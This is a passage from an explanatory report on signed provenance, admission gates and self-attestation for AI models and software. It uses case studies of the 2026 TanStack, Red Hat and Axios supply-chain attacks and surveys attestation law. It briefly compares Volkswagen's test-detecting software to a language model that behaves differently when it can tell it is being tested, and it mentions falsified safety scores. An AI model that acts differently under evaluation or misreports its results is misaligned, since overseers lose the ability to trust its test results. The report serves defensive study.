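A policy can also check less than its description suggests. Sharma's *Supply Chain Security with GitHub Artifact Attestations and Kyverno* gives a complete policy for admitting container images. The post, from a company called Nirmata that sells tools for managing Kyverno, lists "Is the provenance valid?" among the questions the policy settles. The rule requires at least one valid signature from a named workflow on a build record of the right type, but it doesn't check the record's contents. This usefully keeps out images built by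 hand or in another repository, but a signed build record that listed a forbidden component would still pass. Kyverno's documentation also includes an example that turns off the transparency-log check, an option the same page describes as "for testing only". An administrator who copied the example would lose the log's protection without seeing an error.

### The record of the decision

The gate can sign its own verdict, so that other people can rely on it without repeating the checks. SLSA defines a format for this, the verification summary. For M it would contain roughly the following:

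```
subject       model-M    sha256 7c1e...a904
verifier      R's admission gate
time          2026-12-05, 09:14 UTC
policy        Policy 4   sha256 e91b...2f06
inputs        manifest   sha256 a3d8...51bc
              test result sha256 0f72...c6e9
result        PASSED
```

Without the policy's digest, R could loosen the policy later and say that M had met the stricter version. The input digests let an investigator identify exactly which documents the gate received. SLSA lets a verifier omit the input list if the verifier doesn't support that feature, and a reader of such a summary can't tell which documents the verifier received. A subsidiary of R that installs M because of this record knows that R's gate reported the policy as met, but it still depends on D for the score itself.

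*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026), an Internet-Draft that expires in February 2027, covers a different kind of decision, namely whether a system let a single request through to a language model or blocked it. Each receipt contains a hash of the request, the name of the model, the outcome, the policies applied and a time, all under one signature. According to Chueayen, a valid receipt proves that the holder of the key attested to those fields, but not that the decision was correct, that the policies were appropriate or that the named model ever ran.

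Chueayen's other warnings also apply to R's gate. The issuer chooses the timestamp, so a signature shows only that the issuer signed a record with that time on it. R would need an outside log to show that the record existed then. Anyone who steals the gate's key next year can forge records with this year's date, which makes genuine old records doubtful too. The issuer can also leave decisions out. Linking each receipt to the previous one makes gaps easier to notice, but an issuer can still produce receipts outside the chain. Chueayen's remedy is to compare the receipts with a record that the issuer doesn't produce. R's auditor could compare the gate's records with the list of models running on R's servers to find any that bypassed the gate.

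### Changes after signing

Before using a model, companies often quantize it to save memory or merge in an adapter, a small set of extra weights that adjusts the model for a particular task. Either change gives the weight files new digests, so D's signature no longer matches and the gate blocks a model that nobody has attacked. Ayushi and Sharma list quantized and adapter-merged models among the cases where verification still breaks.

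R can sign the altered copy and change rule 1 to accept its own signature as well as D's. The manifest then shows that R's staff made these files, but D's result for B still refers to the old digest, so rule 2 sends the model to quarantine. Quarantine is the right outcome because quantization and fine-tuning can change how a model responds to harmful requests. The sound solution is for R to run B again on the new copy and let rule 2 accept a result signed by R's testers. A busy team may prefer to weaken rule 2 so that it accepts the original model's result along with a signed statement of how the copy was made from it, but that statement can be true even when the original score no longer holds for the copy.

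An adapter that stays in a separate file causes the opposite problem. The application loads M's original weights and then applies the adapter as it runs, so D's files still match the manifest and the gate still passes them, although M may now behave very differently. R has to treat the adapter as part of the model and require attestations for the combination. Sigstore's operator also checks the files only once, before the application starts. If the files are on a shared disk, anyone with write access could change them after the check, so R should make the disk read-only for everyone else.

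Every real gate also has ways around it. Kyverno's "PolicyException" lets chosen workloads bypass a policy without a change to the policy, and Nirmata sells a system of audited exceptions that expire after a set time. Kyverno can also run a rule in audit mode, which reports a violation but still lets the pod start. *ADR 0004*, a design decision record from the attested-delivery software project, describes a gate that begins in audit mode and later moves to refusing pods. The gate also refuses everything when Kyverno is down. This is safer, but a fault in the gate can then stop the company from starting anything, and pressure to switch the gate off will be greatest at that moment. R should record each exception as a separate decision, with a name and an end date. Otherwise its records will show that every model that went through the gate met the policy, but omit the models that bypassed it.

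Expiry dates keep the gate from accepting old results. A tutorial for the security scanner Trivy includes a Kyverno rule that rejects a scan result more than 168 hours old, because researchers keep finding new flaws in old software. Policy 4 allows 90 days for the result on B, after which D has to repeat the test. But the gate checks a result's age only when somebody starts a pod, so a pod that R started in January could still be running in December on a result that the gate would by then reject.

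Withdrawing approval takes more work. A Sigstore signature stays acceptable after its certificate expires, and it does not change if D later finds a serious fault in M. Sigstore relies on signers to watch the log for models that a rogue insider has signed in the company's name, but R has to act on what they find. If R removes D's identity from its list, the gate will refuse all of D's models, including the good ones. Blocking only M's digest is more precise, but the gate will still admit a copy of M with one byte changed and a fresh signature from D's workflow. In both cases R must also find and stop the copies already running.

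### How people read a pass

A gate's verdict usually reaches people as a badge, a green tick or the word "verified". Web browsers have used similar signals for decades. The padlock in a browser's address bar means that the connection is encrypted and that the site has a certificate for its address, but it doesn't show whether the site's owner is honest. *It builds trust with the customers* reports a survey of 1,880 American Chrome users by von Zezschwitz, Chen and Stark. Only 11% correctly took the padlock to mean a secure connection and nothing more, while 74% thought it meant that "the website is secure".

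The misunderstanding affected what people said they would do. When respondents saw a mock-up of an unfamiliar online shop with the padlock showing, 74% said they would probably go on with their order, compared with 50% when the researchers removed it. Among those who mentioned the padlock in explaining their judgment, 88% of people who misunderstood it called the shop trustworthy, compared with 75% of people who understood it. These were survey answers, and the researchers suspect that shoppers think about the padlock less when nobody is asking. Google announced in 2023 that Chrome would replace the padlock with a neutral icon. The Chromium Blog explained that the misunderstanding was harmful because nearly all phishing sites also use encrypted connections, and so displayed the padlock.

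Extended-validation certificates were supposed to give users better information. A company had to prove its legal identity to get one, and browsers then displayed its name or turned the address bar green. Jackson, Simon and colleagues (2007), in *An Evaluation of Extended Validation and Picture-in-Picture Phishing Attacks*, asked 27 people to sort 12 websites into real and fake. The green bar did not help them spot the fakes. In one attack, the page contained a picture of a browser window with a convincing address bar, and participants judged the page legitimate 63% of the time. Those who had read a help page about the browser's security features accepted more of both the real and the fake sites, apparently because they expected the browser to warn them about every fake.

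With 27 participants, that study could easily have missed a modest benefit. *The Web's Identity Crisis* (Thompson, Shelton and colleagues, 2019) had a far larger sample, with millions of browsers in each of two groups. For two weeks, Chrome hid the company name from 1% of its users and kept showing it to another 1%. Users who couldn't see the name were just as likely to submit forms, enter card details and stay on the page. The researchers also surveyed more than 1,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some saw a PayPal or HSBC login page with the wrong country, such as Russia, beside the company's name. No more than 8% noticed anything odd about the country in any version.

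People therefore read too much into one signal and mostly ignored the other. Warnings worked better. In the 2007 study, fake sites with nearly identical addresses fooled participants 48% of the time, but only 11% when the browser displayed a "suspicious page" warning. Thompson and colleagues also recommend warnings over badges. This favors gates, because a blocked model doesn't start, however people interpret badges. But when a model passes, people can still misread what that means.

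Research on image labels suggests the same. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), Höltervennhoff and colleagues studied labels that identify AI-generated images. Some participants in their focus groups worried that people would rely too much on a label's presence or absence, and the experiment found that they did. According to LeeYouk's summary in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), the labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with generated images, but more likely to believe false claims with human-made images and to doubt true claims with labeled ones. People were treating a label about an image's origin as evidence about whether the claim was true. A missing label wasn't a reliable sign of origin either. LeeYouk cites an audit in which four platforms labeled only 61% of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin.

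A seal can also lead people to trust things that nobody checked. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) describes a 1999 study of WebTrust, a seal that certified an online shop's business and security practices. Shoppers who saw it expected better products. Someone who sees a "signed" badge beside a model could similarly assume that the model behaves well because its files are intact. Vendors sometimes encourage this kind of mistake. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) criticizes promotional material for C2PA, the standard for signed records about images, for overstating what the technology does. The paper says the specifications guarantee only that software can detect tampering with the record and some kinds of change to the file.

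A label that was justified by careful checking can stay in use after the checking gets worse. *Verified, not generated* (2026) describes university students who used AI-written study materials labelled "expert-verified" and relied on the label instead of checking the materials themselves. This was reasonable, since they knew the tutor who had done the checking. But the paper warns that students would go on trusting the label if the checking became hasty, for instance because the material grew faster than the time available to read it. It recommends keeping a record of what was checked, by whom and when.

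These studies tested shoppers, students and social media users, and a security engineer may read a badge on a model more carefully. A manager who sees a green tick on a dashboard may not. R could replace the tick with a notice like this one:

```
M was ADMITTED under Policy 4 on December 5, 2026

Checked by R:     the files match D's signed manifest
                  the scanner found no malicious code
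Reported by D:    0 of 3,000 harmful requests answered (not rechecked)
Not assessed:     whether M is safe for your use
```

However, more detail doesn't always make people more careful. In the padlock survey, only 17% of the respondents who saw the shop with no icon and remarked that the padlock was missing said they would go on with the order. After the researchers showed them Chrome's information page, which stated that the connection was secure, the figure rose to 78%, although they had learned nothing about the shop. R should try its notice on a few colleagues first and ask them afterward whether anyone has shown that M is safe.

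## False claims and harmful files that carried valid signatures

Several times in 2026, attackers published malware with build records that passed verification. The best-documented cases involve ordinary software packages, but their signed records used the same in-toto format, Sigstore certificates and public log that model developers use. Older cases involve web programs, cameras and cars. Together, the old and new cases cover all the ways a valid signature can mislead: the signer lies, makes a mistake or loses control of the signing process, or readers infer more than the signer claimed.

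### TanStack: malware from the real release process

TanStack is a collection of free JavaScript libraries for building websites, which developers install from npm, the main public registry of JavaScript packages. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages in about six minutes. They had used a proposed code change to plant malicious files, which TanStack's release workflow later ran. Those files published the packages under the workflow's identity.

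Anyone who installed one of these versions also ran a hidden program. According to OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), a copy of TanStack's security advisory, the program collected keys and passwords for cloud services, GitHub and npm. It then looked for other packages the victim maintained and published infected versions of them.

The malicious versions came with signed provenance records. Kurmi (2026), in *TeamPCP's Mini Shai-Hulud Is Back*, reproduces one, which contained roughly this:

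```
repository   github.com/TanStack/router
workflow     .github/workflows/release.yml
branch       main
builder      GitHub-hosted runner
```

Every line of the record was true, since the package did come from a run of that workflow, in that repository, on the main branch. A developer who checked the record would naturally have concluded, wrongly, that TanStack meant to release the package. A maintainer had merged two harmless changes that evening, and each merge started the release workflow. The tests failed both times, so the workflow skipped its publishing step. The malicious code published the packages anyway, a few seconds before each run ended.

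TanStack had no alert of its own. An outside researcher reported the attack publicly 20 to 30 minutes after the uploads, at first listing 14 of the 42 packages. TanStack's account, reproduced in traeai's *Postmortem*, credits the discovery to one person in its summary and to another in its timeline. One of them is Kurmi, whose company, StepSecurity, says its automated package scanner detected the attack. Kurmi compared a clean version of one package with a malicious one and found that the malicious version had 23 extra files and was 3.7 times as large, differences that a scanner could easily notice.

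Removing the packages took longer than finding them. npm doesn't let publishers withdraw a version that other packages depend on, so TanStack had to wait for npm's staff to do it, and people could keep installing the malware for hours. TanStack acknowledges that it was lucky. The malicious code broke the project's tests, which made the attack easy to notice, and a more careful attacker could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

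By then the worm had reached other publishers. The SLSA project counts more than 170 affected packages, including some from the French AI developer Mistral AI and the automation company UiPath. Mistral (2026) traced its part of the incident to a developer's infected device. The attackers published nine malicious versions of Mistral's npm packages, which didn't work because they referred to a missing file. They also uploaded a version of Mistral's Python package to PyPI, Python's package registry, that stole credentials from Linux machines that loaded it. Each set of packages stayed online for roughly three hours.

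Sharma's *The OpenAI-TanStack incident shows why EU AI Act deployers need supplier-incident evidence* relays OpenAI's disclosure that the attack also affected two of its employees' devices and exposed a limited number of credentials from its internal code repositories. The company found no evidence that the attackers had compromised customer data or its published software. The attack also hit Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software, but outside investigators found no tampering with the code it delivers to users. Months later, in September, The Hacker News' *CrowdSec Says TanStack npm Attack Led to Copy of 170 Private GitHub* (2026) reported that somebody had used a token linked to the attack to copy about 170 private repositories belonging to the security company CrowdSec.

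### The SLSA project's reply

Kurmi described the TanStack records as "valid SLSA Build Level 3" attestations, and other reports did the same. The SLSA project, which defines the levels, accepts that the attestations were cryptographically valid but disputes that they qualified as Level 3.

At Level 2, a hosted service runs the build and signs the provenance, so an impostor who uploads a fake package can't produce a record from the genuine project's repository. Level 3 also requires the service to isolate each build. One build must not be able to add false entries to a cache that another build uses, or influence a later build's environment in any other way. The code being built must not be able to reach the build service's secrets, such as the key that signs the provenance. The attack on TanStack violated all of these requirements. npm's built-in provenance reaches only Level 2, and the project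 maintains that a Level 3 service would have blocked the attackers' route.

A relying party could easily have made the mistake in the reports, because verification would have succeeded at either level. A provenance record identifies the service that built the package but doesn't state a level, so the reader has to know which services qualify for each level.

The project also argues that the attestations accurately recorded what the build system observed. The repository, workflow and branch they listed were all correct. But the attackers' code had obtained the signing identity, so those details were accurate partly because the attackers benefited most from leaving them unchanged.

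Level 3 shows that a service faithfully turned source code into a package, but the source code may itself be malicious. GitHub's current way of reaching Level 3 has developers call a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so they have to trust whoever controls it.

A stricter policy can close some of the remaining gaps, but the most obvious rule, requiring the expected repository, workflow and builder, would have accepted all 84 versions. SLSA has a format for recording how a change entered the source code, including whether anyone reviewed it. That helps against an attacker who gets bad code merged, but TanStack never merged the attackers' code. Checking whether each run succeeded would have caught the attack, because both runs failed, and failed runs don't normally produce packages. The project says monitoring for this could have revealed the attack within minutes, but standard verification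 tools don't do it. It also acknowledges that attackers who fully control the code inside a trusted build can still produce a record that meets the policy.

In independent rebuilding, a second party builds the package from the same source on its own machines, then publishes its copy or compares it with the original. Malicious files planted in TanStack's build system would not have reached the second party's machines. If the same source always builds to identical bytes, comparing the two packages would have exposed the tampering.

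This remedy is much harder to apply to M, because rebuilding it means repeating its training, which is expensive and hard to reproduce exactly. A second party could more realistically repeat a final step that takes little compute, such as quantizing published weights, and compare the digests. The comparison would reveal tampering during quantization but not during training.

### Red Hat: a warning in the record

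Three weeks after the TanStack attack, related malware appeared in 32 of Red Hat's npm packages, which its developers use to build the web interface of the company's cloud console. *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (Red Hat, 2026) reports that the attackers inserted their code through a GitHub account compromised by a malicious extension for the code editor VS Code. Red Hat released no new version of the console while the malicious packages were available, found none of them in its products and told customers they didn't need to do anything. The bulletin doesn't discuss attestations, but Microsoft (2026) found that the malicious versions, more than 90 in all, carried authentic provenance signatures.

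Proulx (2026), in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch*, examined the record for one of them:

```
repository   RedHatInsights/frontend-components
workflow     .github/workflows/ci.yaml
branch       oidc-61fff775
```

A branch is a separate line of work within a repository. Developers usually prepare changes on temporary branches and release from a protected one, often called main. The attackers left Red Hat's protected main branch untouched and created their own branches, each with a counterfeit release workflow. The branch in this record existed for about a second. npm accepted the packages because, for automated publishing, it checks the repository and the workflow's filename but not the branch. A project can restrict the branch through an optional setting. Proulx infers that Red Hat hadn't used it, since uploads from arbitrary branches succeeded, but hasn't seen the configuration.

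The Red Hat record was as accurate as TanStack's, but anyone who looked at the branch would have had reason to be suspicious. Most relying parties check only for a valid record from the right repository, and that check would not have revealed the problem. npm has deleted the package, but the record remains in Sigstore's public log.

Rebuilding might not have helped either, because a second party that started from the source named in the record would have fetched the attackers' version and could have reproduced the malware exactly. A rebuilder has to decide independently which source is genuine.

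GitHub and npm have since made such attacks harder. npm can now hold a release until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, but projects have to turn this on. Proulx thinks it would have stopped the Red Hat attack. In June, GitHub changed a default to stop workflows from fetching outsiders' code the way TanStack's had. heise online's *After cyberattacks* reports that TanStack stopped using the risky workflow trigger and switched off its build caches. In late August, however, Socket's *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026) identified ten malicious versions of another package, all with valid provenance.

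D's release process could fail in the same way. If attackers took control of the workflow that signs M's manifest, they could alter the weights and sign the new digests, and every file would match at R's gate. R's policy offers some protection because it also requires a signed test result for the same digest from D's test team. The attackers would need either a second identity or an altered model that passes benchmark B. This protection disappears if D lets one workflow sign both documents.

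### Exploder, Nikon and Volkswagen

Attackers controlled the signing at TanStack and Red Hat, but in the earliest well-known case the signature correctly identified the signer. ActiveX controls were small programs that a web page could run in Microsoft's Internet Explorer with full access to the user's computer. Microsoft's main safeguard was to have publishers sign them, so that the browser could display the publisher's name and ask the user whether to run the control. In 1996 a programmer, Fred McLain, wrote a control called Exploder that shut down the visitor's computer, and signed it with a certificate from the authority VeriSign.

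The signature correctly showed that the control came from McLain and that nobody had altered it since, but a user who took it to mean that the control was safe was wrong. McLain identified himself openly because he wanted to demonstrate this gap. VeriSign later revoked his certificate. In a sense accountability worked, since everyone knew whom to blame, but it could only work after a computer had shut down. An author with worse intentions could have used the same access to steal files or erase the evidence of which program had done the damage.

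Nikon's failure in 2025 was closer to an honest error. The company had begun to let its Z6III camera sign photographs under the C2PA standard. A signature meant that the picture came from that camera, and a news editor would reasonably infer that the camera had photographed a real scene. A photographer then showed that the camera's multiple-exposure mode could produce a signed image from a picture that the camera hadn't taken. The software had signed the image without properly checking its origin, so the false claim carried a valid signature even though nobody had stolen a key.

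Nikon suspended the service and revoked the certificates it had issued. This was the cautious choice, because no one could tell false images from genuine ones by the signatures alone, but photographers who had done nothing wrong also lost the benefit of their signatures. D would face a similar choice if it found a fault in the software that signs its test results, and would do better if it had kept enough evidence to check each old result.

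Volkswagen's case is a clear example of a lie, although it involved paperwork rather than cryptography. Carmakers need official approval of a model's emissions before they can sell it, and in the United States they apply with test results and a description of the car. Volkswagen equipped about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that detected the laboratory test and reduced emissions during it. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides.

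The laboratory readings were real. Volkswagen deceived regulators by leaving the software out of its applications and presenting the readings as evidence of how the cars would behave in use. Regulators and buyers concluded that the cars were clean on the road. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy when they drove some of the cars on ordinary roads with measuring equipment on board. A language model that can distinguish a test from real use creates a similar problem, even if its developer never intended it.

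### Attacks that a missing record gave away

Provenance has also worked against attackers. On March 31, 2026, attackers published two malicious versions (1.14.1 and 0.30.4) of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests that has more than 100 million downloads a week. According to the lead maintainer, quoted in Openwall (2026), the attackers used a deception including a fake Slack workspace and a Teams meeting to install malware on his computer and steal his npm credentials.

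Those credentials let the attackers upload packages but did not give them a record from the project's release workflow. Trend Micro notes that every genuine release in the 1.x series came from a GitHub workflow and was cryptographically linked to it, while the attackers uploaded 1.14.1 by hand, without that link. Neither malicious version matched any commit, tag or release in the project's repository. Tenable's *Frequently Asked Questions About the Axios npm Supply Chain Attack* calls the missing link one of the clearest signs that the release was unauthorized. Willison (2026), in *Supply Chain Attack on Axios Pulls Malicious Dependency from npm*, suggests treating the lack of a matching GitHub release as a warning sign for any package.

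R could have set its gate to refuse any new version that lacked a build record if the previous version had one. This rule would have blocked Axios 1.14.1 immediately, without anyone needing to know what the malware looked like. It might not have blocked 0.30.4, which belonged to an older series whose earlier releases may not have had build records.

npm didn't apply such a rule, and the malicious versions stayed available for about three hours, according to Datadog. StepSecurity points out that the registry listed the real maintainer as the publisher, so at a glance they looked genuine. The first automated warning came from a malware scanner. The attackers had hidden their malware in a separate package that the new versions of Axios would install. VPNCentral's *Axios npm packages were compromised in supply chain attack* relays a timeline from the security company Socket, whose scanner flagged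 that package six and a half minutes after its publication. That was before the first malicious version of Axios had even appeared. The missing record helped investigators confirm what had happened, but it protected only those who checked for it before installing.

The campaign that hit TanStack also put malware in Mistral's Python package. The TanStack malware had valid records, but the Mistral malware left an obvious gap. GitLab's *GHSA-wx9m-wx4f-4cmg* (2026) reports that the malicious version, 2.4.6, had no matching tag, commit or release run in Mistral's repository, and that the upload bypassed the company's normal release process.

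The table applies three increasingly strict rules to these cases. It assumes that the genuine releases of each project would pass.

| What the gate requires | Axios 1.14.1 | Mistral 2.4.6 (Python) | Red Hat | TanStack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A valid build record from the project's repository | Block | Block | Allow | Allow |
| The same, and the record names the release branch | Block | Block | Block | Allow |
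| The same, and the run that published the package succeeded | Block | Block | Block | Block |

The last rule works against the attackers of TanStack only because they broke the tests. It also needs information from outside the signed record, because a record signed during a run can't show how the run ended. R would have to wait a few seconds for the run to finish and then ask GitHub for the result.

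### Why the cases give no failure rate

Nobody can calculate from these incidents how often validly signed releases are harmful. TanStack alone could count as one attack, 42 packages or 84 versions, and the publishers hit later don't always report whether their infected packages had valid records. Calculating a rate would also require the number of harmless signed releases, which none of these reports provides.

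The known cases aren't a fair sample either. Investigators found the TanStack malware quickly because it was conspicuous, but an attack that nobody noticed would not be listed. An attacker who gives up because a project accepts only signed releases also leaves no incident to report. These omissions bias the record in opposite directions, and there is no good way to tell which bias is larger.

These cases show that the value of a build record depends on how the attackers got in. A thief with only a maintainer's registry password can't produce one, so build records can expose many attacks of this kind, but an attacker inside the release process gets one automatically. Both kinds of attack are common enough to matter. Filippo's *A Retrospective Survey of 2024/2025 Open Source Supply Chain Compromises* lists stolen long-lived credentials, phishing, and flawed GitHub workflows like TanStack's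 among the causes of earlier incidents.

As more projects stop using registry passwords, attackers have more reason to target the accounts and workflows that replaced them, and attacks may be shifting that way. Security researcher Adnan Khan, quoted by Proulx, said npm's newer publishing method "just turns GitHub PATs into the new npm token" (a PAT is an access token for a GitHub account). If the shift continues, a valid record will become weaker evidence that a release is genuine, even though the signature scheme is as strong as before.

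For now, R should react more strongly to a missing record than to a valid one. If a publisher that always supplies records omits one, somebody has either released a version by hand or broken in, and R loses little by waiting to find out which. A valid record rules out one set of attackers, but R still has to scan the files. R can also often wait a day or two before installing a new version. Scanners and outside researchers caught both the TanStack and the Axios attacks within that time.

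## Whether self-attestation makes developers truthful

The attackers who took over TanStack's release process never had to answer for the records it signed. D can't disappear as they did, because it has customers, assets and an address, and people who favor signed claims expect this to keep it honest. Governments have relied on the same expectation for years. They make companies sign statements about their own conduct and have pursued some of those whose statements looked untrue.

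### The US government's software form

The closest precedent for D's attestation is a rule about ordinary software. The Office of Management and Budget memorandum *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain* (Young, 2022), which lawyers usually call M-22-18, told US federal agencies to get a self-attestation from a software company before using its product. The company had to attest that it followed secure development practices from NIST guidance. Agencies could require an outside assessment for critical products, but otherwise the self-attestation was enough.

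The standard form followed in March 2024. *Secure Software Development Attestation Form Instructions* (2024), from CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, required a signature from the chief executive or an employee authorized to bind the company. The signer attested to practices such as separating the systems used to build software, requiring a second login factor and scanning for vulnerabilities. Willfully giving false information could be a crime. The attestation also covered future versions of the product until the company told agencies it had stopped following the practices.

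Much of the form was hard to prove false. The signer attested "to the best of my knowledge" that the company made a "good-faith effort" to keep its source code trustworthy, and that it tracked the origin of components "to the greatest extent feasible". A company that did very little could argue that more wasn't feasible. Every item also described the company's practices, so a company could sign truthfully even if its product had serious flaws.

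The rules made honesty easier in one respect. A company that couldn't attest to a practice could name it, explain how it was limiting the risk and submit a plan to fix the problem. The agency could then ask for an extension or waiver and keep using the software, so a company with a weakness had an alternative to lying. R's Policy 4 gives D no such alternative, because it blocks any model with more than three compliant answers.

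Each agency had to review the forms it received. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) noted in February 2025 that there was no central process for evaluating them and that the public couldn't see the results of any validation. In the Claimant Model's terms, the scheme had claimants, believers and an arbiter, but hardly any verifiers.

The Biden administration tried to fill this gap in its last week. Its order of January 16, 2025 (Federal Register, 2025) said that some suppliers commit to security practices "yet do not fix well-known exploitable vulnerabilities". The order called for contract terms requiring companies to submit machine-readable attestations with supporting records. CISA would check every attestation for completeness and continuously validate a sample against the records. The government would publish the results by company and product version, and the order encouraged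 officials to refer failed attestations to the Attorney General.

CISA's planned sampling resembled the back-checks that helped reduce false reports by Gujarat's pollution auditors. Its weakness was that CISA would have relied on records supplied by the companies it was checking. It also depended on new procurement rules, which had not appeared when President Trump's order of June 6, 2025, *Sustaining Select Efforts To Strengthen the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2025), deleted the whole passage from the Biden order. In its *Fact Sheet* (2025), the White House objected that the Biden order had put "compliance checklists over genuine security investments".

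On January 23, 2026, Vought, who now heads Young's old office, withdrew the basic duty to collect attestations. In memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), Vought called the requirements "unproven and burdensome" and said they had kept agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and had ignored insecure hardware. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and set their own security policies. They may keep using the form, and the law firm Wiley Rein expected many to do so in the short term (*OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach*, 2026).

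SAFECode, a software security industry group, replied that it "didn't find the attestation especially burdensome". Any company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the requirements already, and one attestation was valid for the entire government. SAFECode objected instead that the form covered only some of NIST's practices. It worried that agencies would now each invent their own requirements, and that companies would spend time on custom paperwork instead of security.

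CISA estimated that the form took 3 hours and 20 minutes to complete, which supports SAFECode's point about the paperwork. Adopting the practices could take a less careful company far more work. *Assessing the Response (or Lack Thereof) to the Secure Software Attestation Form* (Mistry, 2024) reported that fewer than one in five of the affected companies were ready, based on a survey of just over 100 security professionals a month before the first deadline. Mistry's employer, Lineaje, sells tools for this kind of compliance, and the survey measured readiness, not security. If the result is even roughly right, though, many companies had to choose between making expensive changes, admitting that they fell short, and signing a false form, which took no longer to fill in than a true one.

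Nobody seems to have measured whether the mandate made software safer or companies more truthful. Vought's word "unproven" is fair in that sense, but neither Vought nor the White House cited evidence that the mandate had failed. It covered all affected software only from September 2024, so it was fully in effect for about 16 months. A researcher could have compared how quickly companies fixed known flaws in products that needed an attestation and in products that were exempt. Without such a study, the episode is weak evidence for either side.

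### Paying for untrue statements

There is better evidence that false statements can cost a company money. The False Claims Act lets the US government recover money from contractors who knowingly submit false claims for payment. "Knowingly" includes reckless disregard for the truth, so a company can't avoid liability by declining to check its claims. The Justice Department now uses the law against contractors that misrepresent their cybersecurity. None of the settlements in this table concerned the common form.

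| Company | Settlement | Date |
|---|---|---|
| ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace | $13 million | November 2026 |
| Honeywell Aerospace | $2,042,518 | September 2026 |
| LOGZONE | $507,144 | June 2026 |
| Swiss Automation | about $420,000 | December 2025 |
| Illumina | $9.8 million | July 2025 |
| A defense contractor and its acquirer | $8.4 million | May 2025 |

The LOGZONE case is the closest to D's signed test score. Defense contractors assess their own compliance with a NIST security standard and report a score between −203 and 110. According to Sidley's *DOJ Reaches $507,144 Settlement with Defense Contractor* (2026), LOGZONE gave itself a perfect 110 in October 2021, and government assessors gave it −170 in February 2024. It would be remarkable for security to have deteriorated that much in 28 months, though it is possible. The government could compare the two scores because LOGZONE had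 reported a number on a published scale, which a promise to make good-faith efforts would not have provided.

Insiders exposed some of the other cases. Starks (2026), in *Defense and aerospace firm settles with government*, reports that ILC's former director of cybersecurity brought the allegations and will receive $2.35 million, about 18% of the settlement. A former Illumina director started the case against that company, and a whistleblower also prompted the $8.4 million settlement that Mayer Brown (2026) describes. The law pays these people because they often know things outsiders cannot see. For D, the equivalent would be an engineer who saw nine failures in the logs and a 0 in the signed attestation.

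The government doesn't have to show that anyone suffered an attack. In the Illumina settlement, it contended that the company's claims were false whether or not a breach had occurred (Sidley, *DOJ Reaches $9.8 Million Settlement with Genetic Testing Company Illumina Inc*, 2025). Illumina had sold agencies gene-sequencing machines with vulnerable software and had allegedly misrepresented its adherence to cybersecurity standards (Bloomberg Government, *Illumina, DOJ Reach $9.8 Million False Claims Act Settlement*, 2025). By the same reasoning, D's false 0 would be actionable before anyone misused M, if a federal agency had relied on it when paying for M.

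These are settlements of allegations, and ILC's parent company paid without admitting liability. They were also slow, as the alleged conduct began in 2018 for ILC and 2016 for Illumina. They also can't show how many contractors told the truth because they feared a lawsuit, since honest reports don't lead to settlements.

### What AI laws make developers state

The US agency NTIA argued that AI companies should have to prove their systems perform as claimed. Its *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) discussed independent certification and compulsory licensing, and reported concerns that licensing could favor companies already in the market. The main AI laws since then still rely heavily on what developers state about themselves.

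The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Providers carry out the conformity assessment themselves for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, including screening job applicants, grading students and assessing creditworthiness. Biometric systems need assessment by an outside body unless the provider has fully applied recognized standards. For AI that serves as a safety component in products such as lifts and toys, the rules for those products determine whether an outside body takes part.

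The provider then signs an EU declaration of conformity, taking sole responsibility for the claim that the system conforms to the Act. The declaration includes the signer's name and function, and the provider must keep it for ten years. Conformity covers matters such as risk management, data quality, record-keeping, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. The declaration is therefore closer to "D followed these rules" than to "M is safe", although the rules require D to assess risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

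If R built a recruitment tool on M, R would normally be the provider of the high-risk system and would have to sign the declaration. M would not need one merely because it is a language model. D would have separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model, including technical documentation.

No provider has to sign yet, because an amendment has postponed the high-risk duties, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in July 2026. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for the listed uses and August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. Once they apply, a provider that gives authorities incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request can be fined up to €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. If the system itself breaks the rules, the maximum is €15 million or 3%. For small companies, the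 lower of the two amounts applies. Providers of general-purpose models also face the 3% maximum, including for misleading answers to the European Commission, which has been able to fine them since August 2026.

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its main duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and, with each new frontier model, a report summarizing their risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether they follow their own framework. Good-faith statements that were reasonable when made are exempt. Only the state's Attorney General can seek penalties, which are capped at $1 million per violation.

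Whether this covers D's sentence depends on what B tests. If the 3,000 requests are for help with biological weapons, a false 0 would probably count as a misleading statement about catastrophic risk. If they are for abusive messages or advice on self-harm, a false 0 might fall outside the law. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they report catastrophic dangers, but unlike the False Claims Act, it doesn't pay them.

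New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. Like SB 53, the amended act requires developers to publish frameworks and prohibits them from making false statements. Developers will have 72 hours to report a safety incident, compared with 15 days in California for most incidents. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

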